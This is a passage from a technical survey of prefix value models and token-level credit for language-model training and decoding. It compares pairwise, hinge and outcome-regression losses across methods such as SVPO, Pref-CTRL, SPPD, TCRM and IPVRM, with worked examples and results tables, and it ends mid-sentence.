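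For the logistic loss with a margin, the best gap $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\gamma+\Delta)/\sigma(\gamma-\Delta) = p/(1-p)$. This gap still grows with $p$ but is larger than the log-odds. The best gaps between A and B at $\gamma = 1$ are as follows.

| Labelling method | Labels favouring A | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary outcomes, ties dropped | 90.3% | 1 | 2.23 | 3.14 |
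| Binary outcomes, ties count half for each side | 75.0% | 1 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Bradley-Terry judge of complete responses | 61.6% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Comparison of exact prefix values | 100% | 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The true difference in value is 0.5 in every row. The logistic gaps depend on the labelling method as well as the prefixes, so two well-trained models can give different gaps for the same pair of prefixes. In the last row, where the labels never conflict, the logistic losses keep widening the gap until a bounded output layer, a regulariser or the end of training stops them.

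### Using differences in score as credit

A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring prefix uses only the order of the scores, so any of these losses could work. Token credit also depends on the size of the differences between scores. In the toy model, the bare prompt has log-odds of 0.20, so the log-odds credit is +1.19 for A and −1.05 for B, while the true advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. Log-odds also exaggerate changes near certainty. Raising the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41.

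Log-odds make it possible to undo the distortion. If sampling shows that B succeeds 30% of the time, its log-odds are −0.85. A's log-odds must be 2.23 higher, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a success rate of 80%. Differences between these recovered probabilities are ordinary value differences.

A hinge loss offers no such conversion. If another opening succeeded 79% of the time, the gap between its score and A's that minimizes the loss would be the same as for B and A. Using these gaps as immediate credit in training would reward a small improvement as much as a large one. If the scores were instead used as a potential, with the actual outcome as the final reward, they would still preserve the optimal policy but could slow learning.

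A bounded head adds a further distortion. If its outputs lie between −1 and 1, it can represent only three levels of quality that are a full margin of 1 apart. A smaller margin allows more levels, such as 21 for $\gamma = 0.1$.

### What the choice of pairs leaves free

Sibling prefixes share everything except their last step, so comparing them isolates the effect of that step. But adding 5 to the scores of both A-G and A-H changes no comparison between siblings. Sibling comparisons therefore leave an arbitrary constant in the scores of each parent's children, and they can't determine whether A-H is better than B-G. Comparing prefixes of equal length leaves one arbitrary constant for each length. Comparing prefixes of different lengths as well leaves only one for the whole prompt.

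These free numbers do limited harm to token credit. They shift the credit for G after A and for H after A by the same amount, so the expected policy gradient does not change. They matter more in a search that must choose between continuations of different parents.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement*, mix three kinds of prefix pairs for legal examination questions. Half are siblings, a quarter are other pairs with the same number of steps, and a quarter have different numbers of steps. They include the equal-depth pairs so that the model can't identify the better prefix from its depth alone. They also discard any pair whose estimated values differ by less than a threshold, because a small gap may reflect an incomplete search. Their training loss also has a "margin", but it is the error tolerated in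 each predicted value, not a gap between two prefixes.

### Labels inherited from complete responses

Existing preference data are the cheapest source of labels. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, cut both responses in a preference pair after $i$ tokens and let the prefixes inherit the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_{c,\le i}) - r(x, y_{r,\le i})\big).$$

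They were responding to a problem with reward models, which can fit complete responses perfectly and still return arbitrary scores for prefixes. In a small check, two people chose the more promising of two cut-off summaries. An ordinary reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on full summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% on summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Each figure covers at most ten pairs, so it is very imprecise, but the pattern matches Nikulkov's larger measurements.

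The inherited label is often wrong for a particular pair. When B-G beats A-H, the label ranks B above A, although B's value is 0.3 and A's is 0.8. Among untied comparisons between a response that begins with A and one that begins with B, 9.7% produce this error. When A-G beats A-H, the label ranks A above itself, and the head learns nothing from it because the two scores are always equal.

Averaging can correct such errors. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$ equals the probability that a response continuing $a$ beats one continuing $b$. With the toy model's Bradley-Terry judge, this probability is 0.616 for A against B, which gives the correct order. The proof assumes that giving each opening a single score can reproduce all these probabilities, which is only approximately true. For example, if a third opening never succeeded, its comparison with A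 would require a score 0.78 below A's, but adding the gaps from A to B and from B to the third opening would put it only 0.75 below.

A preference label is one noisy sample of what may follow each prefix, and it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the prefix itself. The mistake is serious because real prefixes rarely recur. If a solution has 400 sound tokens followed by a slip, and it loses the comparison, the data contain 400 labels against sound prefixes and no better continuation to offset them. The noise in the labels then averages out only if the network treats similar prefixes alike.

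Small differences are especially hard to learn this way. If two prefixes differ in value by 0.01, the toy model's judge prefers the response from the better one in 50.23% of comparisons. It takes about 47,000 comparisons just to bring the standard error down to 0.23 percentage points, which is as large as the preference's gap from 50%.

Real data may be more informative than this example suggests. Nikulkov's trained intermediate outputs predicted most final preferences from half a response, so the first half usually contained a usable cue, at least in his data. That cue may have been style rather than progress. The labels also reflect the dataset's implied continuation policy.

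Rashid and colleagues used the scores to guide a frozen language model's choice of tokens. With greedy decoding, their summaries of Reddit posts received an average reward of 2.06 from a separate full-response model, compared with 1.57 for a similar method that used an ordinary reward model. Sampling raised their average to 2.36. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the sampling version scored −0.88 against −0.97, a difference that was not statistically significant.

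They also prove that this decoding procedure's next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two policies, one optimised for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter, so the procedure doesn't reproduce a single RLHF policy. They accept this because calculating the exact next-token probabilities of a full-response policy would require summing over every possible continuation.

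### Tree-search labels and a hinge: SVPO

Sampling several continuations from the same prefix gives the averaging that preference datasets lack. Step-level value preference optimization (SVPO), which Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, does this with Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeats four operations:

1. Follow the tree from the question to an unfinished leaf, favouring steps that have high estimated values or few visits.
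2. Sample several possible next steps from the language model.
3. If a sampled step ends the solution, check the answer and assign +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. If the step doesn't end the solution, assign 0.
4. Update the average value of every step on the path.

Two steps that follow the same prefix then form a pair, and the step with the higher average is preferred. The search needs only questions with known answers, which came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. No person or judge compared complete responses. SVPO is evidence that a pairwise loss can train a useful value head from checked answers, but it does not show whether ordinary preference labels would be good enough.

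The averages also differ from the prefix values of the original model. On the +1/−1 scale, sampling from the toy policy would give A a value of $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. A search returns more often to steps that have led to correct answers, so its average reflects a stronger continuation policy than the original model's. The zeros for unfinished solutions also pull the average towards 0.

The value head is a linear layer followed by a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. It shares the rest of the network with the policy. In a preliminary stage, the model learns to imitate solutions while the head learns the search values by squared-error regression. The main stage then uses a three-part loss:

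$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \max(0, \gamma - \Delta_V) + \big(\Delta_\pi - \text{sg}[\Delta_V]\big)^2.$$

Here $\Delta_V$ is the difference between the two prefixes' values, and $\Delta_\pi$ is the difference between their summed log-ratio rewards, as in DPO. The operator sg stops the gradient, so the last term adjusts the policy to match the value gap, not the reverse.

Suppose $\Delta_V = 0.2$, $\Delta_\pi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The three terms are then 0.47, 0.80 and 0.09, which sum to 1.36. If the value gap stayed at 0.2, the policy's gap would settle near 0.40, where the push from the DPO term balances the pull from the last term. Once the hinge had widened the value gap to 1, the policy's gap would settle near 1.12. With DPO alone, it would grow without limit. The chosen margin therefore affects how strongly the policy prefers one step to another, even if the search found only a small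 difference between them.

Chen and colleagues compared training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, without using the value head to choose steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers. GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses are two further sets of math problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct solutions | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
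| DPO on complete solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the last term | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

Without the last term, SVPO kept about half of its gain over DPO on three of the four sets and about two thirds on OCWCourses. The step-level pairs and the link between policy and values therefore both seem to contribute to the gain. When the value head also guided a search over steps, accuracy on MATH rose to 67.2%.

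The search results also show why sibling comparisons alone are insufficient. Without the preliminary regression, accuracy on MATH in the same kind of search fell from 67.2% to 56.7%. Keeping three partial solutions at a time became worse than keeping one, because the head's scores were no longer comparable between steps with different parents. Omitting the hinge also reduced accuracy, which suggests that regression alone was worse at separating siblings.

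A large margin harmed the search. Chen and colleagues say it pushed values towards −1 or 1 and made steps hard to distinguish. A margin of zero also did worse than a moderate one. At $\gamma = 0$, a head that gives every prefix the same score already has zero hinge loss, so the loss corrects reversed pairs but doesn't separate tied ones.

### Sampled success rates and ties

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, estimate the usefulness of a prefix by how much it helps other models. They define a prefix's gain for a small "student" model $s$ as

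$$g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) - q_s(x, \varnothing),$$

where $q_s(x, p)$ is the student's success rate when it continues prefix $p$, and $q_s(x, \varnothing)$ is its success rate from the question alone. With the toy policy as the student, A has a gain of +0.25 and B a gain of −0.25.

The data came from 20,000 mathematical solutions by seven models. Zhou and colleagues cut these at several points between 10% and 90% of their length and had six students complete each prefix eight times. They rescaled each student's gains to a common spread, then averaged them over the students. Some pairs are successive prefixes of one solution, which show how its prospects change. Others are prefixes of different solutions whose lengths differ by at most 5%, so that length is not a clue.

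Zhou and colleagues convert the gains to rankings because gains are hard to compare across questions and small differences may be noise. With only eight continuations per prefix, a single student would put two prefixes with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 in the wrong order 22% of the time and score them equally 21% of the time. Averaging over six students reduces these errors. Zhou and colleagues also discard pairs on which the students conflict and label close pairs as ties. The resulting 280,000 pairs are used to train a 4-billion-parameter language model with a small network as its value head.

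The loss is

$$-t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first prefix's score minus the second's. The target $t$ is 1 if the first prefix is better, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie. A tie gives the lowest loss at a gap of zero. For scores of 0.3 and 0.1, it pulls them together with a gradient of 0.05, whereas a clear preference for the first would push them apart with a gradient of 0.45. Without ties, the model would have to learn a definite order for pairs that the data can't separate.

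Subtracting the baseline $q_s(x, \varnothing)$ in the definition of gain has almost no effect on the labels. Both prefixes in a pair continue the same question, so the baseline cancels when their gains are compared. For A and B, the difference is 0.5 with or without it. The baseline can affect only the rescaling of each student's gains, so ranking by gain is essentially ranking by a weighted average of prefix values under six continuation policies.

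In one search that began with 100 sampled candidates, a 3-billion-parameter policy solved 78.0% of 500 MATH problems using the new model's scores and 66.0% using scores from PQM, which learned values from the same pool of solutions. Because the baseline cancels, the improvement is more likely to come from the mixture of students, the filtering or the loss than from using gain instead of value, which is what Zhou and colleagues take the comparison to test.

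The scores also depend on the students' ability. A version that gave more weight to weak students did better at selecting a weaker policy's responses, and one that gave more weight to strong students did better with a stronger policy. A practitioner who wants prefix values for a particular policy should therefore use students of similar ability or sample continuations from the policy itself.

### A pairwise term on final states: Pref-CTRL

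*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong et al., 2024) introduced RE-Control, a method in which a value head can also be used to change a model's internal state directly. The language model stays frozen while a small separate network learns a value for each of the model's states. The target for the final state is a reward model's score for the complete response, and the target for each earlier state is the network's current value for the next state. In the toy model, the target for A would be 1 when G follows and 0 when H follows, and squared-error regression would bring A's value to the average target, 0.8.

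During generation, RE-Control adds a small vector $u$ to the hidden state $h$ and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the predicted value:

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla_h V(h + u).$$

It makes a similar adjustment to the model's raw next-token scores. The edited state then affects the choice of token. This procedure depends on the value function's slope as well as its ranking of prefixes, so even if the function ranks ordinary states correctly, its slope can still point in a bad direction after many edits.

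RE-Control uses no preferences between responses, apart from those behind the reward model. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, add two terms to its regression loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(s_{\text{pref}}) - V(s_{\text{rej}})\big) + \big(V(s_{\text{gen}}) - V(s_{\text{pref}})\big)^2.$$

The three states are the final states of the preferred response, the rejected response and a response the model generated. The paper calls the first term a margin loss, but it is the plain logistic loss with no fixed gap. This term doesn't compare unfinished prefixes. Regression trains the values of earlier states, and the pairwise term affects them only through the weights that all states share.

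The second term is a regulariser that pulls the value of a generated response towards that of the preferred one, even if the generated response is poor. Suppose a 100-token response scores 0 and the preferred response's value stays at 1. The regression averages its error over all the states, so the final state's error has a weight of only 1/100, while the regulariser has a weight of 1. The combined loss for that state would be lowest at a value of about 0.99. Other examples and the shared parameters would moderate this effect, but the outputs are no longer straightforward estimates of the expected score.

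The Vicuna-7B results measure how often three automatic judges chose the generated response over the preferred human response. SHP is a set of Reddit answers with preference labels, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | RE-Control | 66.8% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| SHP | With pairwise term | 72.2% | 67.6% | 50.2% |
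| SHP | With both terms | 73.5% | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| HH-RLHF | With pairwise term | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| HH-RLHF | With both terms | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |

The pairwise term alone was unreliable. On SHP, it raised the figure from the Llama judge by 5.4 points but lowered the figure from the GPT judge by 3.3. On HH-RLHF, it lowered the figures from all three judges. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that the term puts too much weight on separating the two responses, and that the editing then exploits the value function's errors. This is plausible because the logistic loss sets no upper limit on the gap.

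Using both terms improved every figure in the table, but some of the gains were tiny. With a second language model, the Llama judge's figure on HH-RLHF rose from 85.5% to 85.7%. The paper marks this gain as statistically significant, but it is a difference of two responses in a test set of 1,000.

### The value difference as a margin for the policy: SPPD

The margin in a hinge is the same for every pair. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, use the difference between two prefix values as a margin that varies from pair to pair, and they apply it to the policy's loss rather than to a value head's. For two possible next steps $a^+$ and $a^-$ after the prefix $s$, the loss is

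$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h - \gamma\big[V(s \oplus a^+) - V(s \oplus a^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $h$ is the difference between the steps' log-ratios and $\gamma$ now scales the margin. The policy has to separate the steps by more when their values are further apart. For example, let A and B have values of 0.8 and 0.3, with $\beta h = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The margin is 0.5, which raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.85 and the gradient size from 0.45 to 0.57.

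The formula comes from the relation between log-ratios and values in the KL-penalised problem, rearranged to give the immediate reward for a step:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V^*(s) - V^*(s \oplus a).$$

Yi and colleagues assume that preferences between steps follow a Bradley-Terry model of these rewards. But if all the reward comes at the end, A and B both have an immediate reward of zero, so a judge who followed this model would choose between them at random. The actual labels come from a process reward model, which scores partial solutions by their prospects and would score A higher. If preferences depended on optimal advantages instead of immediate rewards, the log-ratios alone would account for them and the formula would need no margin.

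The paper also uses reward shaping to justify changing $\gamma$. Scaling a potential does preserve the optimal policy for a given reward, but the potential cancels only in comparisons between complete responses. It doesn't cancel in the comparison between A and B, so each choice of $\gamma$ predicts different preferences between steps. The argument for the varying margin therefore depends on the experiments.

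Those experiments provide modest support. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 69.6% with no margin, 70.1% with a fixed one and 71.0% with the varying one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 48.8%, 49.2% and 51.2%. Qwen therefore solved about five more problems with the varying margin than with the fixed one, and Llama about ten more. The set-up also left little room for a larger difference. Yi and colleagues kept only pairs whose process scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest margin was at most twice the smallest.

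## Training a value model on every prefix from the final outcome

Pairwise losses compare one prefix with another. A simpler approach uses each response's final score as the target for every prefix in that response. In the toy model, the response A-H gives the prefix A a target of 0, far below A's value of 0.8. But a model trained with squared error on the final scores of many responses still learns the right value.

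### Two targets for a prefix

Suppose the model predicts $v$ for a prefix $s$. Its average squared error over the responses that continue $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - v)^2 \mid s\big] = \text{Var}(R \mid s) + \big(V^{\pi}(s) - v\big)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is smallest at $v = V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the training responses. The best prediction at A is therefore 0.8. Its average squared error is still 0.16, and no model can lower it, because the same prefix can lead to different outcomes. When every outcome is 0 or 1, the same prediction also minimizes cross-entropy.

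A final score used this way is a Monte Carlo target. The alternative is a bootstrapped target, which is the value model's current estimate for the next prefix. RE-Control uses bootstrapped targets for every state except the last.

Bootstrapped targets are less noisy than Monte Carlo targets. At the bare prompt of the toy model, the Monte Carlo target is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.50, while the bootstrapped target is 0.8 or 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 99 responses with Monte Carlo targets and 25 with bootstrapped ones. This reduction depends on having the right values for A and B. If the estimate for A were 0.6, the prompt's value would settle at 0.45 instead of 0.55. Learning can also be slow, because the score of a 500-token response must propagate back one prefix at a time, although a neural network speeds this up by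 sharing parameters between prefixes.

Both methods have the same limitation as inherited preference labels. Real prefixes rarely recur, so the averaging depends on how the network generalises. A lookup table trained on one response would end up assigning the final score to every prefix, whichever target it used.

### Both targets in a reward model: TCRM

Nikulkov combines the two targets in temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), the method behind the 88.9% halfway accuracy mentioned earlier. It adds two terms for each response to the Bradley-Terry loss and needs no new layers or labels:

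$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \Big[ a_{\text{LA}} \sum_{t<T} \big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_T]\big)^2 + a_{\text{sm}} \sum_{t<T} \big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_{t+1}]\big)^2 \Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's output after token $t$, and $r_T$ is the final score. The lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and uses the Monte Carlo target. The smoothness term has a weight of 0.1 and uses the bootstrapped target. If the outputs for a three-token response are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the lookahead sum is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$ and the smoothness sum is $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$. After weighting, the two terms add $0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04$ to the loss.

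Preference labels contain no numerical scores, so the training target for every prefix is the model's own output at the end of the response. Any error in that output carries over to the prefix targets. The continuation policy is whatever mixture of writers produced the dataset.

As in SVPO, sg stops the gradient, so each target stays constant during the update. Without it, the terms would also pull the final score towards the earlier outputs. In A-H, an output of 0.8 after A would pull the correct final score of 0 upwards. Minimising the smoothness term over all the outputs at once would also place each value halfway between the previous value and the expected next one. In the toy model, with the final scores fixed and the bare prompt included, A would get 0.675 and B would get 0.425, which is half the true gap between them.

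In Nikulkov's printed results, when the lookahead term has a weight of 1, final accuracy is 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. But Nikulkov writes that removing the stop-gradient from this term makes final accuracy fall faster as the weight grows, so the captions may be swapped. At the weight of 0.01 used in the main experiments, the stop-gradient makes almost no difference. The case for using it therefore depends mainly on the mathematics.

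The main experiments used about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. They included TCRM, standard reward models, the DPO version of Implicit PRM, and TC-λ, which Maystre, Barello and colleagues introduced for text classification in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025). The target in TC-λ mixes the values of all later prefixes, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per token. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the bootstrapped target, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo target.

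The figures below show how often each model identified the preferred response from the first half of each response.

| Base model | Standard | Implicit PRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
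| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 78.3% | – | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |

The paper's abstract describes a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but the 50% is from the smaller standard models, which scored near chance. The 32B model started at 60.1%. In the Qwen family, Implicit PRM was clearly better than TCRM at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B, and level with it at 4B. But on complete responses, Implicit PRM was 6 to 11 points less accurate than the standard models, while TCRM stayed within 0.6 points of them.

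The jump between 8B and 14B may not be due to size alone. The two largest models were trained with half the effective batch size, so they got twice as many updates in their single pass through the data. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

TC-λ may have trailed TCRM at every size because it used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives the final score a weight of only 0.6% in the target for a prefix 100 tokens from the end. Tests of TCRM's terms on Llama also supported a direct link to the outcome. The lookahead term alone, at its usual weight, gave a halfway accuracy of 77.9%. The smoothness term alone gave 61.1%, although raising its weight to 3 increased this to 82.1% and lowered final accuracy by about one point.

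The new terms may also improve how the model scores complete responses. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, TCRM beat the standard model by 6 to 9 points at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B in the Qwen family. At 14B and 32B, the difference was about one point, in favor of TCRM at one size and the standard model at the other.

### How close the outputs are to expected scores

TCRM's outputs were closer to the final score than any other model's, which Nikulkov considers the strongest evidence that they approximate that score's conditional expectation. However, a model can lower the average squared distance simply by shrinking all its scores. With only the lookahead term, at a weight of 1, this distance fell to 0.23, but halfway accuracy was 68.4%.

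A more direct test checked for systematic errors at each point in the response. Early outputs were too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the responses went on. Exact values would show the same pattern. In the toy model, the correct value at the bare prompt is 0.55, which is 0.45 below the final outcome of 1 for responses that end in G and 0.55 above the final outcome of 0 for those that end in H.

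The remaining, more informative test checks whether the error still to come is correlated with the current output. If the outputs were exact expectations, the two would be uncorrelated. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which means that high outputs should be higher and low ones lower. He measured it separately for chosen and rejected responses. That split would tend to make the correlation negative even for exact values, so the positive result probably reflects a real error.

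TCRM's prefix scores are also less accurate on new datasets. A Llama model had a halfway accuracy of 84.6% on the dataset it was trained on, 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on Anthropic's dialogue data. Its accuracy on complete responses fell by similar amounts, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so the prefix scores don't seem to be more sensitive to the change in data than the scores for complete responses.

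A version trained on mathematical solutions averaged an F1 score of 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best Implicit PRM. The version trained on general preferences scored 23.7, so finding errors in mathematics evidently required training on outcomes of mathematical solutions.

### One model as reward model and critic

Since TCRM already estimates prefix values, it can serve as both the reward model and the critic in PPO. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, either freezing the TCRM critic or training a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter).

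| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

The frozen version used 27% less memory and took 19% less time. An automatic judge compared ordinary PPO with the adapter version of TCRM, which saves memory but no time. It preferred the TCRM policy in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3%, and the rest were ties or depended on the order of presentation. The evidence that the frozen version matches ordinary PPO comes from a separate reward model's scores.

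An ordinary critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, whereas TCRM was accurate from the start. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the ordinary critic became more accurate produced a worse policy, because the policy was not learning during those steps.

These runs don't show that the frozen values were accurate for the changing policy. Each token's advantage was the final score minus the value of the prefix before it, so the value model served only as a baseline. An inaccurate baseline adds noise without changing the expected gradient. PPO settings that use differences between successive values would be a harder test of the frozen values.

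### Correctness labels at every prefix: IPVRM

Gao and colleagues apply the Monte Carlo target to log-ratio rewards. Implicit PRM trains only the sum of a complete response's log-ratios, yet its users read scores from partial sums. The implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) trains every partial sum. It first divides by the number of tokens, because the sums tend to grow with length:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}.$$

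Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model under training. With $\ell = 1$ for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ell \log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1 - \sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big].$$

The margin $m$ was 5 in the experiments, so the loss pushes the values of prefixes above 5 for correct responses and below −5 for incorrect ones. If a response makes an error but later recovers, the loss still pushes the prefixes containing the error above 5. This is appropriate for a value, which measures how likely the response is to end correctly, but not for a judgement of each step.

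With no margin and an unfiltered sample of responses, the best score for a prefix would be its log-odds of success, so $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ would be its probability of success. The margin pushes the score further from zero, by the same formula that widens the gaps in the pairwise logistic loss. If the score could take any value, the best scores would be as follows.

| True success rate | Best score, $m=0$ | Best score, $m=5$ | $\sigma$(score), $m=5$ |
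|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (prefix B) | −0.85 | −5.29 | 0.005 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.83 | 0.86 |
| 80% (prefix A) | 1.39 | 6.10 | 0.998 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 7.08 | 0.999 |

The score ranks prefixes in the right order, but it makes a prefix that succeeds barely more than half the time look very likely to succeed. This is why Gao and colleagues call it discriminative rather than calibrated.

Data selection also distorts the probabilities. The training data included only questions with mixed outcomes, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. In the toy model, this would lower A's success rate from 80% to 77% and B's from 30% to 26%. The distortion is much larger for hard questions. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, the success rate at the bare prompt is 50% in the balanced data.

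The log-ratio form also caps the scores of successful prefixes, as it does in Implicit PRM, so most of them cannot reach the margin. If half of the reference model's 100-token prefixes led to success and shared one score, that score could be at most $10 \log 2 / 100 \approx 0.07$, using the paper's $\beta$ of 10. A model can exceed this on its training responses by raising the probability of their exact wording, but not on new responses in general. The margin is best understood as a way to keep training adjusting the scores.

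The reward models were compared by their F1 score on ProcessBench and by their average accuracy across two sets of mathematics problems when each model selects the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions.

| Base model | Implicit PRM, ProcessBench | IPVRM, ProcessBench | Implicit PRM, selection | IPVRM, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
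| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

Training on every prefix helped much more with locating errors than with choosing between finished solutions. Most of the improvement on ProcessBench did not come from the margin, since the smallest model still scored 37.0 without it. The ProcessBench results come from scoring each step by its own tokens' log-ratios. Scoring the whole prefix instead lowers the smallest model's result to 32.1, even though the loss trains the whole-prefix score.

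Giving later prefixes more weight made the model better at selecting complete solutions, while giving earlier ones more weight made it better at locating errors. Equal weights were a reasonable compromise between the two.

### Updating likely tokens outside the sample: DistRL

A log-ratio model scores every possible next token in one pass, including tokens the policy did not sample. Distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL), from the same paper, uses these scores to update several tokens at each position. When the policy samples A-H in the toy model, an ordinary update uses only A and H. DistRL can also lower the probability of B and raise that of G without sampling either.

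It considers tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 under the policy that wrote the response, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The signal for a candidate $y'$ is the change in the running sum before division by length,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)},$$

and a clipped PPO update weights each candidate by its probability. The tokens actually written also receive a GRPO signal from the final outcome and a combination of later log-ratio signals.

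This local signal differs from a change in value. If the normalised score stays at 2 between tokens 50 and 51, the prospects of success are unchanged, but the running sum rises from 100 to 102 and token 51 gets a credit of +2. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is neither a difference in probabilities nor an unbiased estimate of the eventual return.

They also checked the token signal against outcomes. They cut sampled solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens and completed each branch once. Over 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's signal and the outcome was 0.02, about one standard error from zero. The accumulated prefix score did better. It was higher for a successful branch than for a failed one 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64), compared with 50% for guessing. Even perfect credit would correlate weakly with outcomes here, because one token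 usually changes the chance of success very little and a single completion is a noisy measure of that chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the token signal but doesn't rule it out.

The trained policies had the following average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems, with eight sampled answers per problem (AVG@8).

| Base model | GRPO, outcomes only | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
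|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

For both Qwen models, IPVRM contributed more than the extra tokens did. The paper doesn't report the variation between repeated runs, so a gain of 0.1 or 0.4 points could be due to chance. DistRL also couldn't differ much from an ordinary update, because each position had only 1.33 candidates on average.

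Gao and colleagues argue that DistRL needs reliable prefix values to be effective, but the results with the smallest Qwen model don't fit this claim well. DistRL added 0.4 points with IPVRM and 1.4 with Implicit PRM, even though Implicit PRM was much worse at locating errors.

Keeping the value model up to date was at least as important. On an easy question, most new responses are correct, and in tests with the 1B Llama model, a value model retrained on them without correction soon fell to chance accuracy. The correction gives more weight to the rarer outcome and moves the decision boundary to match the question's current success rate. For the smallest Qwen model, it raised the final average from 15.4 to 16.7.

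### The dispute over sharing one score

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, reject the target that these methods share. They argue that a prefix's value depends on all its possible continuations, while the per-prefix loss uses the reward of the one continuation in the data. Giving every prefix that reward, they say, ignores their different contributions and encourages nearly uniform values. Their alternative requires only the average value along a response to match its reward:

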